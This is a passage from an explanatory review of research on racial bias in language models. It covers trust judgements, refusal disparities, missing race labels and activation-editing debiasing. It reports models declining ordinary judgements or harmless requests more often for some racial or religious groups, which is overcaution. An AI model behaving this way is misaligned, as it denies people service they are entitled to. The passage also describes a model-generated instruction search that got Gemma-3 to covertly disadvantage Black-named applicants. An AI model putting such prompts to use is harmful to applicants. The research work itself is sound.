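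| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

Only Luna had a large racial gap in how often it declined to judge, and the gap was wider when it reasoned more. Terra, OpenAI's larger model, either declined or trusted the reporter almost completely, and it declined slightly more often for white reporters. Haiku declined about three-quarters of the time for both groups. But when race was the only description, it declined to judge "a Black participant" in 90% of sessions and "a white participant" in 70%. In a second run, the rates were 87% and 50%.

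Opus never declined in 1,320 sessions. It rated Black reporters as slightly more trustworthy than white ones, which resembles the favouritism in some of the hiring experiments. Because it overestimated how trustworthy all reporters were, this difference made its rating of Black reporters less accurate.

The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, often produced no answer. A safety filter stopped 54% of its sessions before it wrote anything, and another 11% had no readable answer. The filter stopped 66% of sessions with Black reporters and 41% of those with white reporters. Users would experience this as unequal service, but it does not show how the model itself would have judged the reporters.

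Descriptions other than race also increased declines. Reports from people described as left-handed, tall or late were discarded more often than reports from someone with no description, as markedness would predict.

### Which words the explanations mention

When Luna declined to judge and the reporter was described as "Black", its explanation mentioned the reporter's identity 65% of the time. In Spanish, the models' explanations never mentioned identity when the reporter was described as "negro", the ordinary translation, but they did in 70% of declines when the word was "afrodescendiente". Arnold and colleagues conclude that models apply their norms to particular words and not to the groups those words describe.

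The Spanish evidence concerns what the models wrote about their declines, which can be a poor guide to how often they decline. Luna declined "Indigenous" more often than any other English race or nationality word, in 67% of sessions at high effort, but only 3% of its explanations mentioned identity. The explanations therefore support only the narrower conclusion that some words prompt a model to write about fairness while others for the same group do not.

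The same explanation could also come with very different numbers. Luna wrote that it had no independent information about a Black professor's honesty and gave him 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant but no reason to doubt them either, and gave 0.9. As in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, a reader could not tell from the explanations what determined the decision.

### Instructions and scores

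A developer who noticed the gap might try to correct it with an instruction. Arnold and colleagues tested two such instructions on Luna at low effort. The first was a warning that the reporter's statements "are not always accurate". This is true and should lower the stated reliability a little, and the average did fall from 0.83 to 0.77 when the model judged. But the rate at which the model declined to judge rose from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white reporters, which widened the gap from 21 points to 35.

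The second instruction, meant to remove the effect of identity, was to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter like any other participant. The model then declined to judge between 63% and 93% of the time for every group, including reporters with no description.

Changing the structure of the game worked better. In longer sessions, the same reporter made twelve reports, and the program scored the model's stated reliability after each one:

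score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. If a reporter is truthful 80% of the time, a model that always outputs 0.8 scores 0.84 on average. Always outputting 1 would score 0.80, and always outputting 0.5 would score 0.75, so the best strategy is to output the correct reliability.

Scores alone did not stop models from declining to judge. When Luna, at low effort, received no information about which reports were true, it declined in 97% to 100% of first rounds and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Terra and Sonnet also declined to judge most reporters under this rule, while Haiku declined fewer than before.

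The improvement came when the program also revealed the reporter's chip after each round. Luna's average rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the difference between Black and white reporters with identical records was never distinguishable from zero. Its estimates followed Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from a record:

estimated reliability = (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

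After eight true reports out of ten, for example, this gives 9/12, or 0.75.

Four other configurations also learned from the record. Terra and Sonnet, like Luna, began by declining nearly everyone. Opus began by trusting Black reporters more (0.90 compared with 0.82) and lowered both figures as it saw false reports. The racial gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations according to the paper's abstract, but in all five according to its results section.

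This remedy needs a checkable record for each person. A hospital could eventually compare a patient's reported symptoms with a diagnosis, but a model that sorts patients on arrival has to act before a diagnosis is made. In the first round, the scored models treated people equally mostly by ignoring all of them.

### How far an urn game speaks for real decisions

An answer of 0.5 can be defended in this game. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger, and considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely, would expect 0.5 on average, which is also what Laplace's rule gives before the first report. Most people would presume that a stranger tells the truth more often than not, but the prompt does not require this. However, complete ignorance cannot justify starting from 0.5 in 46% of sessions with Black reporters and 9% of those with white ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence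 of unequal treatment than of bad reasoning.

The setting is also artificial. Race has no bearing on the colour of a chip, and "a Black male professor" is a strange way to introduce someone in such a game, so the wording may have drawn unusual attention to discrimination. Arnold and colleagues did not test implicit cues such as names or dialects. Real software rarely has a model score someone's honesty. A model that summarises complaints or sorts patients must decide how much weight to give a person's account, but other information in the file might make up for a statement it ignored.

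Other experiments show uneven refusals outside the game, at least in smaller or older models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On one set of prompts about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Each group had different prompts, so the wording may explain some of the differences in refusal rates.

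A refusal can also protect the group it concerns. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) swapped the target group in 800 hostile requests, such as one for an essay arguing that a group should not hold important jobs. Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Among nationalities, requests about Mexicans were always among the three most refused, while requests about Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. If models extend this caution to harmless requests, the groups they protect most from abuse may also receive the least help. Comparing the two experiments suggests that this happens to Jewish people, but the experiments tested different models.

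### Names that receive no label

A model can also decline to guess someone's race from their name, by refusing or answering "Unknown". *Who Gets Counted?* examines the consequences in a sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race.

Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of the voters who had reported one of the four main groups, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. A small classifier trained on voter files was right 90.0% of the time on the same people. When the researchers let it skip the half it was least certain about, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. Much of Haiku's apparent skill therefore came from skipping the harder names.

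Haiku gave no usable label to 75% of Black voters, 68% of White voters, 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. About a quarter of the sample was Black, but only 9.7% of the labels Haiku gave were "Black". A researcher who dropped the missing answers could seriously underestimate the number of Black voters without noticing anything wrong with the accuracy of the remaining labels.

Missing answers can distort comparisons even when the labels are correct. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap appeared to be 10.3 years with Haiku's labels. When the researchers used self-reported race but included only the people Haiku had labelled, the gap was about 8.7 years. Leaving out the people Haiku hadn't labelled therefore accounted for about 4.4 of the 6 extra years, and wrong labels accounted for the rest.

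The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out made the group look younger. Weighting the remaining voters to restore the correct racial proportions would not help, because the selection happens within each group. "Unknown" may be the appropriate answer for an ambiguous name, but researchers distort the results when they drop those voters from the analysis.

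The researchers also tried filling the missing labels with those of the voter-file classifier. This almost eliminated the error in age but increased the error in the party gap between Black and White voters. The actual gap was 52.9 points, with 73.3% of the Black voters and 20.4% of the White voters registered as Democrats. Haiku's labels alone understated the gap by 19 points, and the combined labels understated it by 26. A statistical method estimated it to within about one point by modelling party and race together and using the probability of each race instead of a single label.

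The number of missing labels also depends on the request. In a trial on 200 voters, Haiku labelled half of the names when given the standard wording, but only 1% when the researchers asked for an "ethnic or cultural background". Telling it that the labels were for aggregated research raised the share to 82%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. Adding a voter's county made Haiku answer less often, perhaps because the request looked like a question about an identifiable person.

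### What an audit should do with missing answers

Social scientists had this problem in experiments on people. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) discusses a study in which researchers emailed American election officials a question about voting. Officials replied to 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino White names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. This comparison was no longer fair because some officials would reply only to a White name, so the two sets of replies came from different kinds of officials.

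Coppock describes three remedies. One is to calculate the highest and lowest differences possible given the missing replies, but here they were −66 and +65 percentage points, too far apart to be useful. Another is to look only at officials who would reply to either name. The original experiment had sent emails in matched pairs, and where both officials in a pair had replied, Latino names received friendly replies 5.6 points less often. The third is to count a missing reply as unfriendly, which gave a difference of 6.1 points. The faulty comparison had given a difference of only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

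All three can be more informative for language models. Luna might have declined to judge mainly the Black reporters it would have trusted least, so Arnold and colleagues calculated a range for its extra trust in Black reporters. They equalised the decline rates by removing sessions with white reporters, once starting with the highest trust and once with the lowest. At high effort, the extra trust stayed between 0.010 and 0.092, so declining was unlikely to explain it. Researchers can also see directly which texts receive an answer in both versions.

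Applying the third remedy requires knowing what happens after the model declines. If a recruiter's software skips applicants without a score, a decline should count as a rejection. If it sends them to a human reviewer, the decline may only delay their applications. In the urn game, 0.5 is the right value because the model ignores the report.

Treating a refusal as an ordinary piece of text does not work, as Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, for example whether to help them find housing. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 58 of 60 requests about helping North Koreans and 33 of 60 about helping Americans. (Caution about sanctions might explain some of this.)

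Kashif and colleagues then gave the refusals to seven tools that score text for bias, including word lists and other language models. None identified the difference in refusals. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so most of the tools that could tell responses apart rated it as unbiased. Including refusals therefore made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. One word list seemed to detect the problem, but only because it contained "can" and the software had split "can't" into two parts.

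They recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias in completed answers. They also suggest a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer, like the partial refusals that Khorramrouz and Levy count. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) goes further and counts requests for clarification as "soft refusals". That makes sense when the task requires an answer, but in a conversation a question may be more helpful than a guess, so counting these replies separately is safer.

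Automatic counts of refusals also need checking by hand. Llama wrote 20 of its refusals about North Koreans with a curly apostrophe in "can't", and the original filter missed them because it searched only for a straight one. As a result, the model appeared to refuse requests about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as requests about Americans, when the true figure was 1.76.

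## Can the attribute be removed inside the model?

Deleting a name from a text leaves the colleges, places and hobbies from which a model can infer the person's race. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can instead edit its activations (the values it computes as it runs). If nothing in the activations varied with race, the answer couldn't vary with race either, whatever cues the text contained. But researchers can only remove the information they can find, and they may also remove other information with it. Ordinary users of closed models can't edit activations, so the experiments use open-weight models.

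### Finding a direction for race

Researchers treat the activation for a single token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each of its numbers. To find a direction for perceived race, they run the model on many texts with Black names and on the same texts with White names. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

d = m₁ − m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two group averages. Dividing *d* by its own length gives *u*, a direction of length 1:

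u = d / ‖d‖

The position of an activation *v* along this direction is v·u, the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

Averaging over many names cancels out most of what is specific to each one, such as the spelling of Darnell, but it keeps anything else that the names in a group share. If the Black names on the list also suggest a lower social class, the direction will partly represent class as well as race.

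The method also assumes that race varies along a straight line. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested this for a range of identities by training two kinds of classifier to recognise a group from a model's activations. One was linear, so it could only take a weighted sum of the activations, and the other was a small neural network that could combine them in more complicated ways. Across eight datasets and eleven types of model, the linear classifier did very slightly better overall.

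The neural network did better on a large set of online comments and on tweets labelled for African American English. Many of the tweet runs failed, so the result for tweets is uncertain. If it holds, a linear edit may be least complete for dialect, which caused much larger gaps than names in Törnberg's experiments.

### Adding, zeroing and moving to the midpoint

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. The average is (2, 1) for the first group and (0, 1) for the second, so *d* is (2, 0) and *u* is (1, 0). Only the first number varies with race. A researcher who has this direction can edit an activation in three ways:

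adding: v′ = v + αd

zeroing: v′ = v − (v·u)u

midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u)

The number α sets the strength of the push, and *b* is the point halfway between the two groups, which is 1 in this example. For an applicant whose activation is (3, 4), the edits give:

| Edit | First number | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, with α = 1 | 3 + 2 | (5, 4) |
| Zeroing | 3 − 3 | (0, 4) |
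| Midpoint | 3 − (3 − 1) | (1, 4) |

Adding a direction to the model's activations shifts every applicant by the same amount, so two applicants who were three units apart stay three units apart. This doesn't hide the attribute, but it can change the model's behaviour or test what the direction does. For example, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes adding a dialect direction so that a model continues a text in the user's dialect instead of switching to standard English. The strength has to be tuned, and *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) proposes trying a range of values and measuring both fairness and accuracy at each.

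Zeroing and midpoint editing remove all differences between people along the direction by giving everyone the same position on it. In this example, zero is exactly the second group's average position, so zeroing would make the model process every applicant as a typical member of that group, at least along this direction.

Zero can also be far from both groups. If the averages had been 102 and 100, zeroing would have moved everyone's value by about 100 units, outside the model's normal range, while the midpoint edit would have moved a typical person's value by one unit. Something like this may have happened when Karvonen and Marks tried zeroing. It worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. The researchers suspect this is because Gemma-3 has unusually large activations.

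Both edits resemble older methods. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, researchers train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, remove the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier. LEACE, from 2023, uses a single calculation to make the groups' average activations identical, so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute from the activations. Karvonen and Marks point out that these methods were mainly for word representations and for models that summarise a text in a single activation. These methods also need labelled data, and labels for every token of a long document are rarely available.

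### Closing the gap in hiring

Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit to the hiring decisions described earlier, in which text about a real employer led models to favour Black candidates. They derived the directions from decision scenarios written by a language model, in which names signalled race and gender, rather than from résumés. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens for each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They then divided each number in the difference by how much it usually varies, so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate the direction. While a model read a résumé, they moved the activation of every token, at every layer, to the midpoint for both race and gender.

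The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. It worked with Meta's text, and also with text from General Motors and a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

A gap can also close because the model has stopped working properly, for instance if it rejects everyone, but that didn't happen here. In the simple setting, where there was already little bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. The score fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B, which is a noticeable loss. An average over so many subjects could also hide more specific damage, such as worse answers about the history of segregation.

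The result is stronger evidence that the model relies on race than a swap can give. A swap shows that the name changed the answer, while the edit also shows that the change passed through a particular part of the model's calculations, because blocking that part closed the gap. The directions came from names, yet the edit also worked when only a college signalled race, so the model must represent names and colleges partly in the same way.

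But a direction built from names may also contain class, so closing the gap by removing it doesn't prove that the model responded to race alone. To separate the two, researchers could first remove a class direction found using only White names, then measure how much of the racial gap remains.

### When the edit does not carry over

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had more mixed results with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model read a short profile with a name typical of one of four racial groups and decided whether to admit the person to a university or hire them.

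Instead of taking a difference of averages, they searched for a subspace, which is a set of directions considered together. The search used pairs of applicants. For each pair, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt for both applicants and transplanted part of one into the other:

H′ = (part of H₁ outside the subspace) + (part of H₂ inside the subspace)

If the subspace holds the race the model inferred, the transplant should have the same effect as giving the first applicant the second one's name. A program adjusted the subspace to make the two effects match as often as possible. For Gemma, they matched in up to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

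Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits. One replaced the contents of the subspace with the average over applicants of all races, which is the midpoint edit extended to four groups. The other removed the contents entirely, like zeroing. To measure bias, they ran each profile with all four races, recorded a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four answers:

bias score = 100 × average standard deviation over all profiles

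A profile that the model accepts under two races and rejects under the other two scores 50, the maximum. The table shows Gemma's results.

| Task and edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Admissions, averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| Admissions, removed | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 2.6 |
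| Hiring, no edit | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 8.6 |
| Hiring, averaged | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 5.3 |
| Hiring, removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The difference in acceptance rate between the most and least accepted groups in hiring fell by 80%, from 7.5 points to 1.5. Like a flip rate, the bias score counts every decision that changes with the name, whichever group benefits. Most of the bias score that remained in hiring therefore did not reflect consistent favouritism. In admissions, White applicants went from the most accepted group to the least accepted.

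The perfect bias score in the last row means little, because removing the race subspace made Gemma reject every job applicant. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same result in both tasks. The race subspace also had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the activation's 2,048.

Llama was harder to correct. Averaging reduced its bias score by 32% in admissions but did not help in hiring, where its preferences were strongest.

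Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the subspace from admissions works in other settings. It cut Gemma's bias score on hiring decisions by 63%. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging disrupted the decisions, reducing the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%.

Stating the applicant's race in the profile reversed Gemma's preferences. It accepted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging the race subspace brought the groups' acceptance rates much closer together, but averaging the entire activation did too. The improvement may therefore have had little to do with race in particular.

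These results are hard to reconcile with those of Karvonen and Marks, whose directions worked in settings very unlike the scenarios they came from. Model size could matter, since Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, which may represent race more consistently. The methods also differ. Changing a single direction disturbs much less of an activation than changing 500 dimensions does. Nguyen and Tan also chose their subspace for its effect on the final answer, at the last token before the model gives it. The subspace may therefore hold some of the model's leaning towards yes or no as well as the applicant's race, and that leaning would depend on the layout of the prompt.

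### Equal answers with race still inside

A model can treat two groups equally and still represent the difference between them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer and shrank to almost nothing only at the last layer.

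To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the model's activations for 32 White-named applicants it had approved. At the middle layers, with a strength of 40, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for approved Black-named applicants in the opposite direction changed few decisions, and no shift turned many denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, decisions about Black-named applicants were the easiest to change.

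Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that post-training suppresses the influence of race without removing the information, so an audit of outputs alone can miss a hidden bias. The first part fits their evidence well, but it is less clear that the hidden information amounts to a bias. A strength of 40 means adding 40 times the difference that a change of name normally makes. That difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so the added amount is about 40% of the activation's size. A change that large may make a model do things that no real application would make it do.

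As a placebo, the researchers repeated the test with differences between two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names, and far fewer decisions changed. This isn't conclusive, because those differences were much smaller to begin with and the researchers multiplied them by the same strengths, so the placebo interventions were weaker. A better control would scale both kinds of difference to the same length.

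They also showed that someone could exploit the information. A second model searched for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective of its four best instructions led Gemma-3 to approve 38% of White-named applicants and 10% of Black-named ones. However, that instruction told the model to consider whether an applicant's name suggested social credibility, which comes close to asking for discrimination. The least effective of the four produced a gap of only two percentage points. If a developer had really removed race from the activations, instructions like these should not have been able to exploit it.

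### Features, neurons and attention heads

A single direction may combine several concepts, so some researchers look for smaller parts to remove. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language or a particular city. In principle, researchers could switch off the features for a stereotype and leave the rest of the model's information about a group intact.

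Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried this on Gemma-2 9B. They asked it to match names to racial groups, which tests legitimate knowledge, and to assign a race to each of 41 professions, which can only reveal stereotypes. For the professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from an even split between four groups:

KL divergence = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) )

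P(c) is the share of answers that name group *c*, and R(c) is the share that group would have if the answers were split evenly. The result is zero when the two shares match for every group and grows as the answers concentrate on one group.

The researchers chose features in two ways. They looked for features with a large effect on the probability of the model's answer, and for features that tended to be active whenever a particular group appeared. They then set the top 100 features at each layer to zero.

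Removing the features with a large effect on name matching reduced the racial skew in professions by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by only 2%. Recognising a group and stereotyping it are therefore at least partly separate in this model. When the researchers removed only the features that met both criteria, the racial skew could rise by more than 95%. This is surprising, because features that meet both criteria should be the safest to remove.

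Their results for education suggest how removing features can backfire. They compared the model's answers about the education each profession requires with official American statistics. Removing the features with the largest effects increased the error by 75.5%. The model had lost the information it needed to tell professions apart, so it gave the most common answer, "Bachelor's degree", for almost all of them. Removing features chosen by the other criterion reduced the error by about 31%.

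The average skew can also fall while the skew for some occupations rises. After the most successful edit for race, the skew fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. The features mostly responded to formal or technical language rather than to race, which suggests that the model was linking a style of work with a racial group. Tripathy and Buckmann also used an autoencoder to look for race features in Gemma-3 and found none, although adding the whole race direction had changed the model's decisions. Race may be spread over many features, or their autoencoder may have been too small to separate it out.

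D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, studied even smaller parts, neurons and attention heads, in two very small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. A neuron here is one number in a layer's output, and an attention head is a part of the layer that carries information from one token to another. He first looked at single neurons that were far more active for stereotyped sentences than for others, some by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Removing them one at a time hardly changed how likely the model was to produce the stereotype, and in 41% to 51% of cases made it more likely. The large factors may mean little, because dividing by an activation close to zero gives a huge number.

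He then trained a probe, a classifier that reads activations, to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Removing around 5% of the neurons in the attention heads, chosen for their importance to the probe, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But the models themselves barely changed. Llama preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58.2% of pairs before the edit and 57.7% after it, where 50% would mean no preference.

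D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so if a researcher removes one set of neurons that carries a stereotype, the stereotype can still reach the answer by other routes. It is also partly present before the first layer, since a probe could identify stereotypes from GPT-2's initial word representations 73% of the time.

Another explanation is that the model never used those neurons for its choice. A probe finds neurons that carry information about the attribute, but the model's choice need not depend on them. In that case, the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on stereotypes, whereas if the signal is redundant, the model relies on it heavily and the edit was too small. Removing progressively larger sets of neurons, along with random sets of the same size, could help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a failed ablation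 is poor evidence that a model doesn't use an attribute.

### Hints in a conversation

The edits so far target information about an applicant or a group. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove what a model picks up about its own user. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained hints about race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and the other had neutral remarks instead. Both ended with a request for five films.

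Hints that the user was Black changed the film recommendations of all five models tested, but hints that the user was White changed none. The models may already treat a user whose race is not indicated much as they would a White user when recommending films. The more the hints changed a model's activations, the more its recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87.

To remove the effect, the researchers used a version of zeroing with adjustable strength:

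v′ = v − α(v·u)u

With α = 1, this is ordinary zeroing. At a strength of 5 in Qwen3-8B, the share of recommended films associated with the hinted race fell by 0.128 in conversations that also contained hints about age, or about two fewer films across three lists of five. Pushing along a random direction changed the share by only 0.001, so the effect was specific to the identified direction.

However, a strength of 5 multiplies the activation's position along the direction by −4, which would turn the 3 in the earlier example into −12 rather than removing the hint. The strongest results therefore come from pushing the model well past neutral. They are better evidence that the direction can control the recommendations than that the model is ignoring race. The higher strength also hurt general performance more, with MMLU scores falling by up to 2.8 points at 5 but staying within 0.6 points of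 normal at 1.

The edits were often not selective. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and attributes, trying to remove one attribute's influence while another was also present. Content associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven combinations, and content associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removing gender in Mistral barely changed the films associated with race, but removing race in Qwen also removed much of the effect of age.

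Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may also represent topics more than identity. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because of the subject, regardless of what the model infers about the user. A placebo conversation about a friend's Kwanzaa party could test this. If it shifted the recommendations as much as a conversation about the user's own party, the model would be responding to the topic.

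### What a straight-line edit leaves behind

Even a perfect linear edit can leave information in a form that linear methods cannot detect. Suppose that, along some axis, half of the first group are at −1 and half at +1, while everyone in the second group is at 0. Both groups average 0, so there is no difference in averages to remove. A linear classifier, which applies a single cut-off on this axis, can't separate the groups. A classifier that squares each position first can separate them perfectly, because everyone in the first group is then at 1 and everyone in the second is still at 0.

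*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that suitable classifiers can still partly recover protected attributes after earlier erasure methods, including some that trained a network to hide them. It proposes a method that targets non-linear traces directly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) addresses the same problem. Its tests include race as an attribute and models ranging from BERT to one with seven billion parameters.

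Schröder and colleagues found that linear classifiers usually do as well as neural networks, but this doesn't rule out such traces. The two may do equally well on unedited activations because the linear signal is the easiest to use. Once an edit has removed that signal, the neural network may detect a weaker one.

How much a leftover trace of the attribute matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to share activations without revealing patients' ethnicity needs to remove every trace, because an attacker can train any kind of classifier on them. An employer who wants equal decisions only needs to stop the model from using the information. The model could still use a leftover trace, since most of its layers include non-linear steps, but a probe cannot show whether it does. The better check for the employer is to repeat the counterfactual swap on the edited model, with cues that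 were not used to find the direction.

### Erasure without labels

All these methods require researchers to know, or at least signal, which group each text belongs to. Many organisations don't hold this information about the people they serve. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the group labels with text that people had written about themselves.

They used answers from four Stack Exchange forums, where users ask and answer questions, and trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was helpful from a language model's activations. Many users also have a short profile, which may mention a job, a university or a native language. For each answer *i*, the researchers took the activation xᵢ for the question and answer, and the activation hᵢ for the author's profile. They then calculated how the two vary together:

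Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, ranks the directions in *x* by how strongly they vary with the profiles. The researchers removed the top 50 and trained the classifier on what was left. The removed directions should contain most of what an answer reveals about its author, even though nobody has specified what to look for.

The table compares this with the group's usual method, which uses labels. The gap measures how much the classifier's success at recognising helpful and unhelpful answers varies between groups. The figures are averages over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

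| Groups and forum | Gap before, in points | With labels | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names, Stack Overflow | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Similar names, English | 9.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Profiles often did better than labels, perhaps because a label such as "India" carries less information than a paragraph about someone's life. The label method also removed fewer directions in these tests. The tests did not cover race or religion. The name groups came from a program that sorts names by similarity, so they may reflect ethnicity only loosely.

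Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The largest drop, from 61.0% to 57.1%, was in the country test on the Mathematics forum. Guessing would score about 50%, so the classifier lost around a third of its advantage over guessing. This loss may explain some of the reduction in the gap, because a classifier that guesses treats every group alike. Removing 50 random directions hardly changed the gaps, but it hardly changed accuracy either, so that control can't show how much of the improvement comes from a weaker classifier.

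## Why do results differ across models?

The same test can give different results on two models. In the urn game, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to judge Black reporters far more often than white ones, while Claude Opus 5 never declined. Such differences could come from post-training, reasoning before the answer, the language of the prompt, the company that developed the model, or the text it was trained on. The best evidence concerns post-training, because researchers can test some models before and after it.

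### Post-training

Developers of open-weight models often release a base model, trained only to predict text, alongside an aligned version that has also had post-training. A consistent difference between the two should therefore come from post-training.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on word associations. In the explicit test, the model rated how far it agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver" and "white" to one such as "wallet". In the implicit test, it paired the words itself. Post-training cut agreement with the stereotype from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the implicit test, the post-trained model matched "black" with the negative word 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the base model and the 50% expected from random pairing.

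The researchers suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours. To check, they took the activations for these words from the implicit prompts and transplanted them into a new prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. They then calculated a score:

race-blindness = rise in the probability of "color" − rise in the probability of "race"

In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the aligned version scored 0.188 on the ambiguous words, almost the same as when the prompt labelled them as colours (0.189). The base version scored −0.022, leaning slightly towards race. Overall, the aligned version was 52.2% less likely than the base version to read the words as race. It could still represent race when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, where it scored −0.345.

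Sun and colleagues infer that a model applies what it learned about racial bias only when it represents race. They therefore tried to strengthen the aligned 8B model's representation of race. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial lowered the rate to 42.4%. Training only the earlier layers worked just as well and did less damage. After this training, the model failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of questions in follow-up tests, compared with about 17% after training the later layers or all layers.

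These edits add race to the activations, whereas the edits that closed the hiring gap removed it. The two results are compatible because the model could already infer the candidate's race from the names in the hiring tests.

It is less clear that post-training made the model more prejudiced. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" is not a judgment about people, but Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. When names replaced the ambiguous words, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. The meaning of "Black" is clear in most CVs and medical records. Recognising that a word refers to a group may also help only where post-training has taught the model a norm about that group. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, naming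 the dialect made the bias worse.

### Did developers overcorrect?

Törnberg suspected that models called people with Black names more hireable because developers had overcorrected for a familiar kind of discrimination. If this is right, base models should show little or no such preference.

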